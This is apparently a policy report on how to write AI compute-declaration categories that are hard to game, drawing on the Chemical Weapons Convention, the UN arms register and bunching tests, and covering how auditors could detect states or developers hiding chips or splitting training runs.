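Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform larger, older ones, and many techniques improve a model without adding to its training compute. Hooker concluded that current compute cutoffs would probably fail to reduce risk.

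In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle check it. They accepted that it is an imperfect measure of risk and should not determine on its own which safeguards a model needs.

Models of the time offer some support for both sides. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released seven months after Falcon 180B, outperformed it on common tests even though Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters. But Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained its model on much more data. Some of the evidence against judging models by parameter count is therefore weaker as evidence against judging them by training compute.

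DeepSeek's R1 is stronger evidence for Hooker's argument. Released in January 2025, R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, and matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Training V3 took about a third of the compute set as the EU's cutoff, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 added little. A register with that cutoff, 10^25 floating-point operations, would have left out one of the most capable models at the time.

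*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, reached a similar position to Heim and Koessler. It found that training compute works best as a low-effort initial filter and that lawmakers should not use it alone. It added that models for text, images and other media take very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not indicate how many people will use a model.

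The advantage of outside verification is still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that existing rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions it reviewed has an independent technical way to check them.

Supporters also argue that a compute cutoff affects very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a few would carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The number affected depends on the cutoff. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's cutoff, and none was known to exceed 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens more were likely to pass the EU's cutoff within months. A fixed cutoff can therefore cover a growing number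 of ordinary models while missing an efficient one like R1.

How much such misses matter depends on what else the rules contain. The EU can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a developer above the cutoff can argue that its model is not among them, so the cutoff mainly determines who has to prove what. In a register that lists only models above a cutoff, a model below it goes unreported unless another line on the form covers it.

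### Capability, cost and revenue tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use levels of capability to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. These tests are more closely related than compute to the danger that worries governments, but no one can run them until a model exists, while a developer can estimate compute months earlier. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, so a developer that wants a low score can get one by testing poorly.

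The EU's legal standard also poses a problem for a register because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, an older one could stop meeting the definition without becoming less dangerous. A register should use fixed descriptions of capability and keep a model on the list until its owner shows that it never met them.

New York's original law counted a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed take about 70 million H100-hours to perform 10^26 operations. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but $98 million at $1.40, so a fall in rental prices could have taken the same training run out of the definition. The amended law dropped the cost test.

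Both states now use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. According to Cooley, a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, and the test spares small companies. But a startup could spend $1 billion of its investors' money on a model before it sells anything, and a military laboratory may have no revenue at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found generic tests based on the developer generally undesirable. An international register could reasonably use revenue to decide how much detail a company has to supply, but it should not use revenue to decide whether a model counts.

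## Drafting AI categories that are harder to game

Many gaps in arms registers arise because a single definition determines both which items the agreement covers and which ones states must report each year. UNROCA's 25 km cutoff keeps the form for missiles short, but it also excludes a rocket with a 20 km range from the missile category altogether. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead covers every toxic chemical but requires regular reports on only some of them. An AI declaration could also define what it covers separately from what states must regularly report.

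### How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon

According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. It counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

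This rule is called the general purpose criterion. A water company can hold tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into bombs to poison people. The condition about quantities makes it harder to claim a false purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not justify holding five tonnes.

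The criterion would be a poor reporting rule on its own, because almost every chemical company holds something toxic. The convention therefore lists the chemicals that matter most for inspections in three schedules. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the reporting rules from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Part VII covers Schedule 2 chemicals, Part VIII covers Schedule 3 chemicals and Part IX covers unlisted chemicals. The first row of the table draws on *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). All amounts are per year.

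| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Routine inspections start above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no uses except as weapons | Any amount, except at research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 g in total | Any declared amount |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
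| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The last row covers factories that make nothing on the schedules. Many nerve agents contain phosphorus and fluorine, so a pesticide plant that already handles these elements could probably switch to weapons more easily than most plants. The UK government's guidance on OPCW inspections (2016) gives the plants' "versatile production capabilities" as the reason for including them.

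The detail required also falls from one row to the next. A Schedule 2 site reports how much of each chemical it made and why. A Schedule 3 site gives only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A site in the last row does not have to name its chemicals, and gives its location, main activities, approximate number of plants and a rough total.

Two further rules make the cutoffs harder to avoid. A Schedule 2 site must file if it passed the cutoff in any of the previous three years or is expected to pass it in the next one, so a factory can't drop off the list by cutting production for a year. States also report national totals for each chemical on Schedules 2 and 3, and the annex itself sets no minimum for those totals. A company could take its sites off the list by splitting production among many small ones, but its output would still belong in the national total.

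### The Novichok agents as a test

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with the nerve agent A-234 in the English town of Salisbury. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing a similar agent. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

A-234 is one of the Novichok agents, which the Soviet Union developed in secret during the Cold War. None of them was on a schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because doing so could have exposed intelligence sources and publicized a new class of poison.

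The attack was already a breach under the general purpose criterion, as Chemistry World notes, and so was the use of chlorine in Syria. If the schedules had defined what counts as a chemical weapon, the attackers would have used a chemical outside the treaty. The absence of Novichok agents from the schedules did affect routine reporting, because a state that made one to test protective equipment, which is a permitted purpose, did not have to tell the OPCW.

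Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own proposal. After Russia dropped one disputed element, the members approved both by consensus in November 2019. These were the first changes to the treaty's schedules, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. States then had to declare facilities that worked with the newly listed chemicals.

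The two family entries each describe a basic structure and list the parts that can vary, so a chemist who swaps one listed part for another gets a chemical that the entry still covers. A third entry names only one Novichok agent. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that this would let someone develop closely related agents outside the schedule, and that the schedule was missing another Novichok family.

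On 20 August 2020, less than 11 weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW (2020) found that the agent resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not on the schedule. The general purpose criterion still covered it, but the list did not, even though it had been written with this kind of weapon in mind.

The new entries also did not apply to facilities that no longer existed. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the laboratory at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents originated. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it did not have to declare the laboratory under the new entries. The treaty is stricter about older weapons work because it required states to declare any site that had made a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for weapons since 1946.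 An AI register could likewise cover clusters that existed on an earlier date, including any since dismantled.

### Rules for an AI declaration

An AI version of the general purpose criterion would cover every processor that can train or run AI models, whatever its speed, owner or location. A schedule would name chip models and set the cutoffs for annual reports. A state would have to answer another government's questions about a chip that was covered but not on the schedule, and members could add the chip without renegotiating the treaty.

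The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a purpose, but most uses of AI chips are lawful, so an AI clause has to depend on what a chip can do. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty whose definition of AI chips can cover hardware designed for something else, if it can be effectively repurposed.

The table turns past failures and successes into wording for the reporting rules.

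| Rule | Case behind it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second test for capability | UNROCA counts a small boat if it can launch long-range missiles | A chip counts if it meets the cutoff for processing performance or the cutoff for memory bandwidth. |
| Add up everything under common control | Japan built torpedo boats that were each small enough to be exempt | A company and its affiliates must add up their chips at all sites before applying the cutoff. |
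| Include a residual line | Rockets with a 20 km range appear nowhere on UNROCA's form | State the number and total processing performance of all other AI chips in the country. |
| Use size bands | Five navies built cruisers close to a 10,000-ton limit | Report each cluster as 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000 or over 100,000 H100-equivalents. |
| Give every exemption a number | The Soviet rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 vehicles outside the limits | A state may report up to [number] H100-equivalents as one total, without locations. |
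| Disregard arrangements made to avoid reporting | The Soviet Union moved army divisions to its navy | Chips still count if avoiding a declaration was a main purpose of dividing or reassigning them. |

The two versions of the draft treaty show what a second test adds. The version on the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a cluster by speed alone. The longer version adds a memory test, which takes far fewer H20s to meet than the speed test. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a memory limit as a possible first response if developers learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters. It considers a lower size cutoff only if the memory limit fails, because smaller clusters are harder to track and tracking them is more intrusive.

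**Common control.** UK government guidance (2025) on the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the cutoff to the combined production of all plants on a site. If three plants are expected to make 20, 25 and 15 kg of a Schedule 2 chemical, the total is 60 kg, below the 100 kg cutoff, so none has to be declared. If they were expected to make 40, 35 and 30 kg, the total would be 105 kg and all three would have to be declared.

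Totalling computing capacity by site is not enough for AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers, which would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. Machines in a divided run don't need to communicate constantly; those that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The developer should calculate the total because it may be the only party that knows about all the capacity it rents.

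**The residual line.** *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. A residual line, which reports the total computing power of chips outside the named categories, would help show whether this matters. If that total grew from 2 to 15 percent of a country's computing power, other governments would know to look at those chips more closely. Manufacturers and importers could supply the total from their sales records, so individual owners would not have to file anything.

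**Size bands.** If a form has a single cutoff of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 1,050 can remove 60 and avoid the whole report. With the bands in the table, it would drop one band but still have to report. Companies would have some incentive, though, to stay just below any band that brings inspections, so the duties should increase gradually. The lowest band might require only a location and a total, and the highest a full list of chip models, network connections and main uses.

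AI categories could include exemptions with numerical limits, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under the Convention, a factory that unavoidably produces a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is no more than 3 percent of its output and the site remains subject to declaration and inspection. Similarly, an AI register could excuse a weather-forecasting cluster from detailed reports if the cluster used no more than 3 percent of its computing time for AI, but still require it to be listed.

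Rules for AI declarations can ban arrangements made to avoid reporting. Under the draft treaty, states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to keep a cluster from counting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a training run to splitting payments to evade money-laundering rules. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money comes from a legal source.

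Because motive is hard to prove, drafters should rely mainly on the other rules and keep this clause for arrangements they did not foresee. The clause could require the owner to explain any reorganization that removes a large number of chips from the declaration.

### An invented national declaration

Suppose a state has chips with a total processing speed of one million H100-equivalents. Its declaration form covers only civilian clusters on its own territory with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, and excludes chips below a performance cutoff. These figures are invented.

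The state has 500,000 H100-equivalents in large civilian clusters, which it lists on the form. Ten companies each own 20 separate clusters of 750, for another 150,000. One million slower chips, with the speed and memory of an H20, add a further 150,000. The armed forces have 100,000, and companies based in the state rent 100,000 abroad. In the last column of the table, all chips except the slower ones are assumed to be H100s.

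| Form | What it adds | H100-equivalents on the form | Coverage by speed | Coverage by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow form | Large civilian clusters | 500,000 | 50% | 24% |
| Plus common control | Clusters split below the cutoff | 650,000 | 65% | 32% |
| Plus a memory test | Chips designed below the performance cutoff | 800,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Plus a numbered exemption | Military chips, as one total | 900,000 | 90% | 95% |
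| Plus control abroad | Rented chips | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

Adding the memory test raises the share of the state's chips covered by 15 percentage points when chips are measured by speed, but by 59 points when they are measured by memory. Each H20 has slightly more memory than an H100, so the million slower chips have more memory than all the state's other chips combined. A government worried about how many AI models its rival can run would therefore find the narrow form much less informative than it would expect from the 50 percent figure. If the slower chips also had little memory bandwidth, the memory test would miss them too, and only the residual line would include them.

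Real groups would often overlap, unlike the ones in this example. Slower chips that the armed forces kept in many small clusters, for instance, would appear in the declaration only if three of the rules were in place together. A drafter who tested each rule separately could wrongly conclude that none of them made any difference.

The military line reaches 90 percent only if the state gives the true figure and not just a ceiling.

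The last step can cause double counting. The country where the rented chips are will probably declare them too, so adding the two countries' totals would overcount by 100,000 chips. If the chips' owner is based in a third country that also declares them, the excess is 200,000. Listing the 100,000 rented chips in a separate column, outside the world total, avoids this.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem, because importers and exporters often reported different quantities. According to a WTO publication, they agreed in 2008 on what "import" and "export" mean in their declarations. For chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central registry of each chip's owner and location, which owners would update after every sale. The registry would also need to record large rentals, because renting a chip changes neither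 its owner nor its location.

### The costs of broader rules

In the last year charted by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, India had 574 declared sites that make unlisted organic chemicals, compared with 41 for Schedule 2, 39 for Schedule 3 and one for Schedule 1. The unlisted chemicals, the broadest category, account for 88 percent of the declared sites. The convention keeps this manageable by asking these sites for little detail and limiting inspections. A country can receive at most 20 routine inspections a year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites combined. In India, that would cover about 3 percent of those sites.

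The draft AI treaty sets its cutoff at 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting hobbyists, since 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also suggests an optional phased start, in which states would declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give officials time to prepare for smaller clusters, but also give states more time to hide them.

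**Secret programmes.** Military totals can reveal a build-up even without locations. If a state's figure rose from 100,000 to 160,000 in a year, its rivals would know it was expanding quickly. Reporting the figure in a wide band would hide the increase, but a register is supposed to reveal such changes.

Putting an item on a schedule can also reveal a secret, as Western governments feared with the Novichok agents. A state that knew about a rival's secret chip might not want to propose adding it by name, but a general clause would cover the chip without anyone having to describe it.

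**Disputes over wording.** In February 2026 five European governments announced that tests on samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had found epibatidine, a poison that occurs naturally in South American frogs. Epibatidine is not on any schedule. Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026) reports that Russia denied the allegations and its representative argued that the poison was outside the OPCW's mandate.

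The United States replied in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) that the convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin" and that Schedule 1 already lists saxitoxin, another natural poison. The American reading is much closer to the text. But winning the legal argument does not guarantee consequences. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, told Meduza he expected little more than "diplomatic ping-pong".

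A clause covering any processor that could run AI would probably cause more disputes, because even a phone can run a small model. The clause would need a minimum, such as one-hundredth of an H100-equivalent per device, and a rule that smaller devices still count when they work together. The minimum is also a cutoff, but it is so low that few developers would gain anything by designing devices below it.

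### False returns and undeclared sites

Suppose the state in the invented example also has 200,000 H100-equivalents in a secret data centre. The broadest form still covers 100 percent of its chips, because the rules require it to declare the data centre. But its return would list only one million of its 1.2 million, or 83 percent, and no change to the definitions would add the missing 200,000.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same problem despite its broad definition. The *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026) expressed concern that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons. Members can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* notes that states have hesitated to do so in cases of alleged chemical weapons use.

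AI declarations would also need outside checks. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that developers' reports do not replace external oversight. The draft treaty would combine declarations with chip sales records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections. It still calls secret projects with undeclared chips a significant challenge.

A broad definition does make a discovery easier to act on. If inspectors found the secret data centre, the state could say under the narrow form that the centre was military and it did not have to declare it, whereas under the broader form it would have to explain why its declared total was 200,000 too low.

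## Testing whether a category is being gamed

A gap between a state's return and other evidence could mean a secret data centre, but the history of UNROCA suggests checking more ordinary reasons first. When Laurance and colleagues compared the 1992 returns with each other and with SIPRI's data, they acknowledged that governments could have cheated, but they found no evidence that any had and could explain every discrepancy in some other way. This does not prove that every government was honest, because a plausible innocent explanation can be wrong.

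Discrepancies were also very common. The 1992 returns covered 192 separate transfers.

| Result of comparing exporter and importer | Transfers in 1992 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both reported the transfer, with similar numbers | 51 | 27% |
| Both reported it, with clearly different numbers | 17 | 9% |
| Only one reported it, although both filed returns | 73 | 38% |
| The other state filed no return | 51 | 27% |

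If the auditor leaves out the last row, the two sides confirmed 51 of 141 transfers, or 36 percent. For 2017, Wezeman found 81 export entries that an importer's return could have confirmed, and 20 (25 percent) matched. The match rate was lower even though Wezeman counted numbers up to 25 percent apart as matches, while the earlier study allowed a difference of up to 15 percent.

Nobody has measured how much of the mismatch comes from definitions. Wezeman lists three causes but does not estimate the share of each. States interpret the categories differently, count a transfer on different dates, and disagree about whether a lease or loan is a transfer. In 17 of the 90 mismatches from 1992, both sides had put the weapons in the same category, so the definition was probably not the main problem. The other 73 could have had any of the three causes.

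Some of the largest mismatches were between allies with no obvious reason to hide anything from each other. The United States declared sending 492 tanks to Greece, while Greece declared receiving 347. But both reported the same 72 howitzers in a transfer linked to the CFE Treaty, and Laurance and colleagues found that numbers generally agreed for such transfers. Shared procedures may therefore remove many discrepancies without changing the definitions.

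A perfect match does not prove that a return is complete either, because both sides can leave out the same transfer. Russia's delivery of at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017 was public knowledge, but neither country declared it. Wezeman's possible explanations for such cases are mistakes, miscommunication and an agreement to omit the transfer.

### Five explanations for the same gap

Suppose outside sources credit a state with 30 armed patrol ships, but its return lists only 20. The register has a cutoff of 500 tonnes and covers ships "armed for military use". There are five possible explanations for the missing ten.

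| Explanation | What happened to the ten ships | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Badly fitting category | They are 300-tonne boats of a type the navy has used for decades | Whether the fleet looked the same before the rule |
| Honest difference of interpretation | The state thinks a ship with only machine guns is not "armed" | Whether it applies the same reading to all its ships, and to its neighbours' |
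| Designing below a cutoff | The navy ordered them at 490 tonnes because of the rule | Clustering and timing |
| Reclassification | The navy gave them to the coast guard | Timing, and how easily it could take them back |
| False return | They are 800-tonne navy ships that the state left out | An outside count |

Only a false return breaks the rules, and a state can file one by mistake. The first two explanations require no intent. A government is harder to believe if it reads "armed" narrowly for its own ships but broadly when it complains about a neighbour's, so an auditor should ask each state to write down its reading before a dispute begins.

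### Clustering below a cutoff

If designers shrink ships to avoid a cutoff, there should be more ships than expected just below it and fewer than expected just above. Economists call this pattern bunching. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews the method of testing for it, which was first developed to study taxes.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, applied this test to cars in Japan, where fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises. Under the rules in force until 2008, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 km per litre once a car weighed 1,520 kg. A manufacturer with a 1,480 kg car could therefore gain by adding 40 kg, but would gain nothing more from extra weight until the next step. A register creates the opposite incentive, to stay below the cutoff.

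Ito and Sallee sorted the car models on sale into 10 kg groups, with one entry for each version of a model in each year it was on sale. They drew a smooth curve through the groups away from the steps to estimate how many entries each group would have contained without the rule, then adjusted the curve so that every extra entry at a step came from the lighter weights just below it. At 1,520 kg they found 285 more entries than expected, or 3.75 times the expected number. They estimated that the rule had led manufacturers to make about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

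An auditor can use the same method on ships. In this invented example, the auditor estimates the expected numbers by fitting a straight line to the counts in the groups furthest from a 500-tonne cutoff. Those counts fall by one ship from each group to the next.

| Tonnes | Expected ships | Actual ships | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425–449 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 450–474 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 475–499 | 21 | 39 | +18 |
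| 500–524 | 20 | 7 | −13 |
| 525–549 | 19 | 14 | −5 |
| 550–574 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 575–599 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The excess of 18 below the line equals the shortfall of 13 + 5 above it, as the auditor would expect if designers had shrunk 18 ships. If each ship moved from the middle of its old group to the middle of the 475–499 group, the average reduction was about 32 tonnes. An excess without a matching shortfall would suggest another cause, such as a popular new class of 480-tonne ships that navies bought in addition to larger ones.

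The auditor can't get these figures from the register alone, because a register does not list ships below its cutoff. The test needs an independent list of ships on both sides of the cutoff, with accurate tonnages. If the tonnages come from governments, a cluster at 490 tonnes could consist of 490-tonne ships or of 600-tonne ships with false papers.

The auditor cannot tell from this result which 18 of the 39 ships would otherwise have been larger. The test is also unreliable with small numbers. With a tenth as many ships, the auditor would expect about two in the 475–499 group and find about four. If counts vary randomly around an average of 2.1, four or more will turn up about one time in six. UNROCA recorded only 33 warships of all sizes in its first year. Ito and Sallee had the same difficulty at a few steps where there were not many cars.

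If one navy ordered all 18 ships to a single design, the cluster reflects one decision, so an auditor should count designs or orders as well as hulls. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, reports that standard tests detected clusters too often in simulations with household incomes. Following the same households or firms over time corrects the problem.

Clusters can also have innocent causes. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that 60 of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips had a power rating between 200 and 300 watts, because a standard plug-in card can draw only about 300 watts without special equipment. A regulator who set a cutoff at 301 watts would find a large cluster below it that had nothing to do with the rule. A regulator can also create a cluster by fitting the cutoff to an existing product, as BIS has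 done with chips.

The absence of a cluster near the cutoff is informative only if avoiding the rule was worthwhile. Ito and Sallee cite one study in which livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit, and another that found no sign of firms doing the same to avoid US air-pollution rules.

### AI chips and models near legal cutoffs

There appears to be no published clustering test of AI chips or models. The closest work on chips is by Del Sozzo and colleagues, who compared the 102 Nvidia chips with the American export rules. They describe the chips in the A800 and H800 as "basically identical" to those in the restricted versions, and list the L2, L20 and H20 as designed mainly for export.

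Because so few products fall near the cutoff, comparing near-identical chips gives stronger evidence than a statistical test would. An auditor can see exactly what the manufacturer changed and which condition of the rule the change avoided. The same approach works when a state sells a shorter-range version of a missile it uses itself.

For AI models, the main obstacle is poor data on training compute. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's cutoff for systemic risk, and another 22 that were probably below the cutoff but could have been above it. When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch estimates compute from a model's test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated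 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the cutoff.

An error of that size would hide any cluster. If ten developers had all stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the cutoff, a typical error would spread the estimates between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Confidential figures from developers would be more precise, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes. A cluster in those figures could therefore come from how developers counted compute as well as from how much they used.

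### Did the change follow the rule?

The Japanese evidence is convincing mainly because the government moved the weight steps. When new targets arrived in 2009, the clusters at the old weights disappeared and new ones formed at the new weights. A preference for 1,520 kg cars could explain a cluster at that weight, but not why it disappeared when the targets changed.

Ito and Sallee also followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012, after the government introduced a subsidy of about $1,000 for cars that beat an efficiency target based on their weight. Most of the ordinary cars that qualified had become both heavier and more efficient. Very small cars served as a comparison group, because they faced nearly the same target whatever they weighed and their manufacturers had little to gain from extra weight. Most of the small cars that qualified had become more efficient and slightly lighter.

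To apply this test to a register, an auditor needs three dates: when the rule first became public, when it took effect, and when the designers fixed the ship's size or the government ordered the change of owner. If the 39 ships below 500 tonnes were all designed before the first public draft, the cutoff is unlikely to have caused the cluster. The auditor can also compare them with ships that the rule would not affect, such as 300-tonne boats from the same shipyards. If those became smaller too, the cause may have been a budget cut.

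When an item changes owner, the auditor should also ask what else changed. A patrol ship that moves to the coast guard and gets a new crew, base and job has probably changed roles. If the same sailors still run it from the same naval base, the transfer may exist only on paper.

Timing cannot establish motive, especially with only one case. A state that reorganizes its forces in the year a treaty opens for signature may be responding to the treaty, to a new government or to both. Governments can also act before a rule is public, because their own diplomats are negotiating it. A Soviet general said that army divisions had been moved to the navy in 1987, but that date did not settle the dispute over them. Warships also take years to design, so a response to a new cutoff might not appear until long after the audit has ended.

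### Can the owner reverse the change?

This test measures the time and money needed to restore an item and compares the cost with that of a new one. Suppose a state removes the guns from 40 armoured vehicles worth £5 million each and stores them in the same depot. If refitting each gun takes two days and costs £50,000, the state can recover a £200 million force for £2 million, or 1 percent of its price. If the state has cut up the guns and replacements cost £2 million per vehicle, the figure is 40 percent, and its neighbours would probably have months of warning.

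Unlike looking for clustering, testing whether a change is easy to reverse works for a single vehicle and does not depend on anyone's motives. If the change is easy to reverse, that is a reason to keep the item on the form, perhaps on a separate line, even if the state had a good reason for making it. But it does not show that the state plans to reverse it. An irreversible change can also be deliberate avoidance, as when a navy permanently gives up 30 tonnes of equipment to get a ship below the cutoff. The neighbours then lose information but also face a slightly weaker ship.

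The auditor needs access to the item to judge how much reversing a change would cost, and the owner has a strong incentive to exaggerate that cost. The test is also less useful for computing clusters than for weapons, because an operator can change what most chips do through software alone. For clusters, an auditor should assume that any change of use is cheap to reverse and concentrate on changes to the hardware.

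### Comparing the declaration with an outside total

The first three tests cannot find an item that nobody knows about. To find one, the auditor needs a total from a source that the declaring state does not control. For AI, the best source is probably chip sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and argues that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

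The comparison works like a stock count in a warehouse. All the figures here are invented.

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the country | 1,000,000 |
| Less chips re-exported or scrapped | 120,000 |
| Expected stock | 880,000 |
| Declared in the named categories | 700,000 |
| Declared on the residual line | 60,000 |
| Declared under a numbered exemption | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | 70,000 |

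Without the residual line and the exemption, the gap would have been 180,000 chips, and the auditor could not have told how much of it the rules allowed. The test does not identify the cause of the remaining 70,000 gap. The chips might be in a secret data centre, in warehouses, or smuggled out of the country. A 5 percent error in the delivery figures would be 50,000 chips, which could explain most of this remaining gap.

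Sales records are much weaker evidence about a country that makes its own chips, because the manufacturer may answer to the government that files the return.

Electricity use is a rougher guide. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling might bring the total to between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts per chip. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should therefore use 12 to 16 megawatts. If the meter shows 16 megawatts, the declaration could be accurate, or the site could be using only 1.2 kilowatts per chip and have about 3,300 undeclared chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) develops a more careful version of this calculation, which sets an upper limit on the hidden computation that a site's power readings allow.

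Finding undeclared sites is harder, because the power used by a small group of chips can be hidden in the normal load of a factory or office building. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts. It also estimates that, excluding data centres and cryptocurrency mines, fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power for that to be under a fifth of their load. At the same rate, 16 chips would draw only about 26 kilowatts, which could be hidden in many more buildings. But a developer that split a 10^26 FLOP training run into groups of 16 chips would need about 130 sites, and each additional site would require more people to know about the run.

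Electricity use also becomes a weaker signal as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after two years the same computing would need 39 percent as much electricity. It recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also comparing declarations with sources such as suppliers' records, infrared satellite images, news reports and social media posts.

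For conventional arms, the outside total usually comes from trading partners or from SIPRI, and small numbers are again a problem. The submarine that Germany declared for South Korea in 1992 did not join the South Korean navy until January 1993, so a comparison for 1992 alone would have shown one export and no import. Adding up three or four years of returns removes most such gaps but delays any warning.

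### Trying to beat a draft before adopting it

Drafters can find many weaknesses before any state has a reason to exploit them. They give a team the draft, a realistic inventory and a budget, and ask it to leave as much capability off the form as it can without making a false statement. The team should not include anyone who wrote the draft, because people tend to read their own wording as they meant it.

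The result is most useful when expressed as a cost. Suppose a draft covers navy ships of 500 tonnes or more, and the team starts with an invented fleet of 40,000 tonnes, all of which counts. The team moves six patrol ships totalling 9,000 tonnes to the coast guard, which costs £2 million for paint, paperwork and retraining. It also redesigns four planned ships to weigh just under 500 tonnes each, which costs £20 million and removes another 2,000 tonnes. The first move costs about £220 per undeclared tonne and the second £10,000. The drafters should therefore fix the ownership rule before they spend time on the cutoff. They can then have a different team test the new draft to see whether the cheapest way to avoid declaring ships has become more expensive.

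AI researchers have already tried a similar test. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could train a model similar to Llama 3.1 405B while keeping every cluster within a draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

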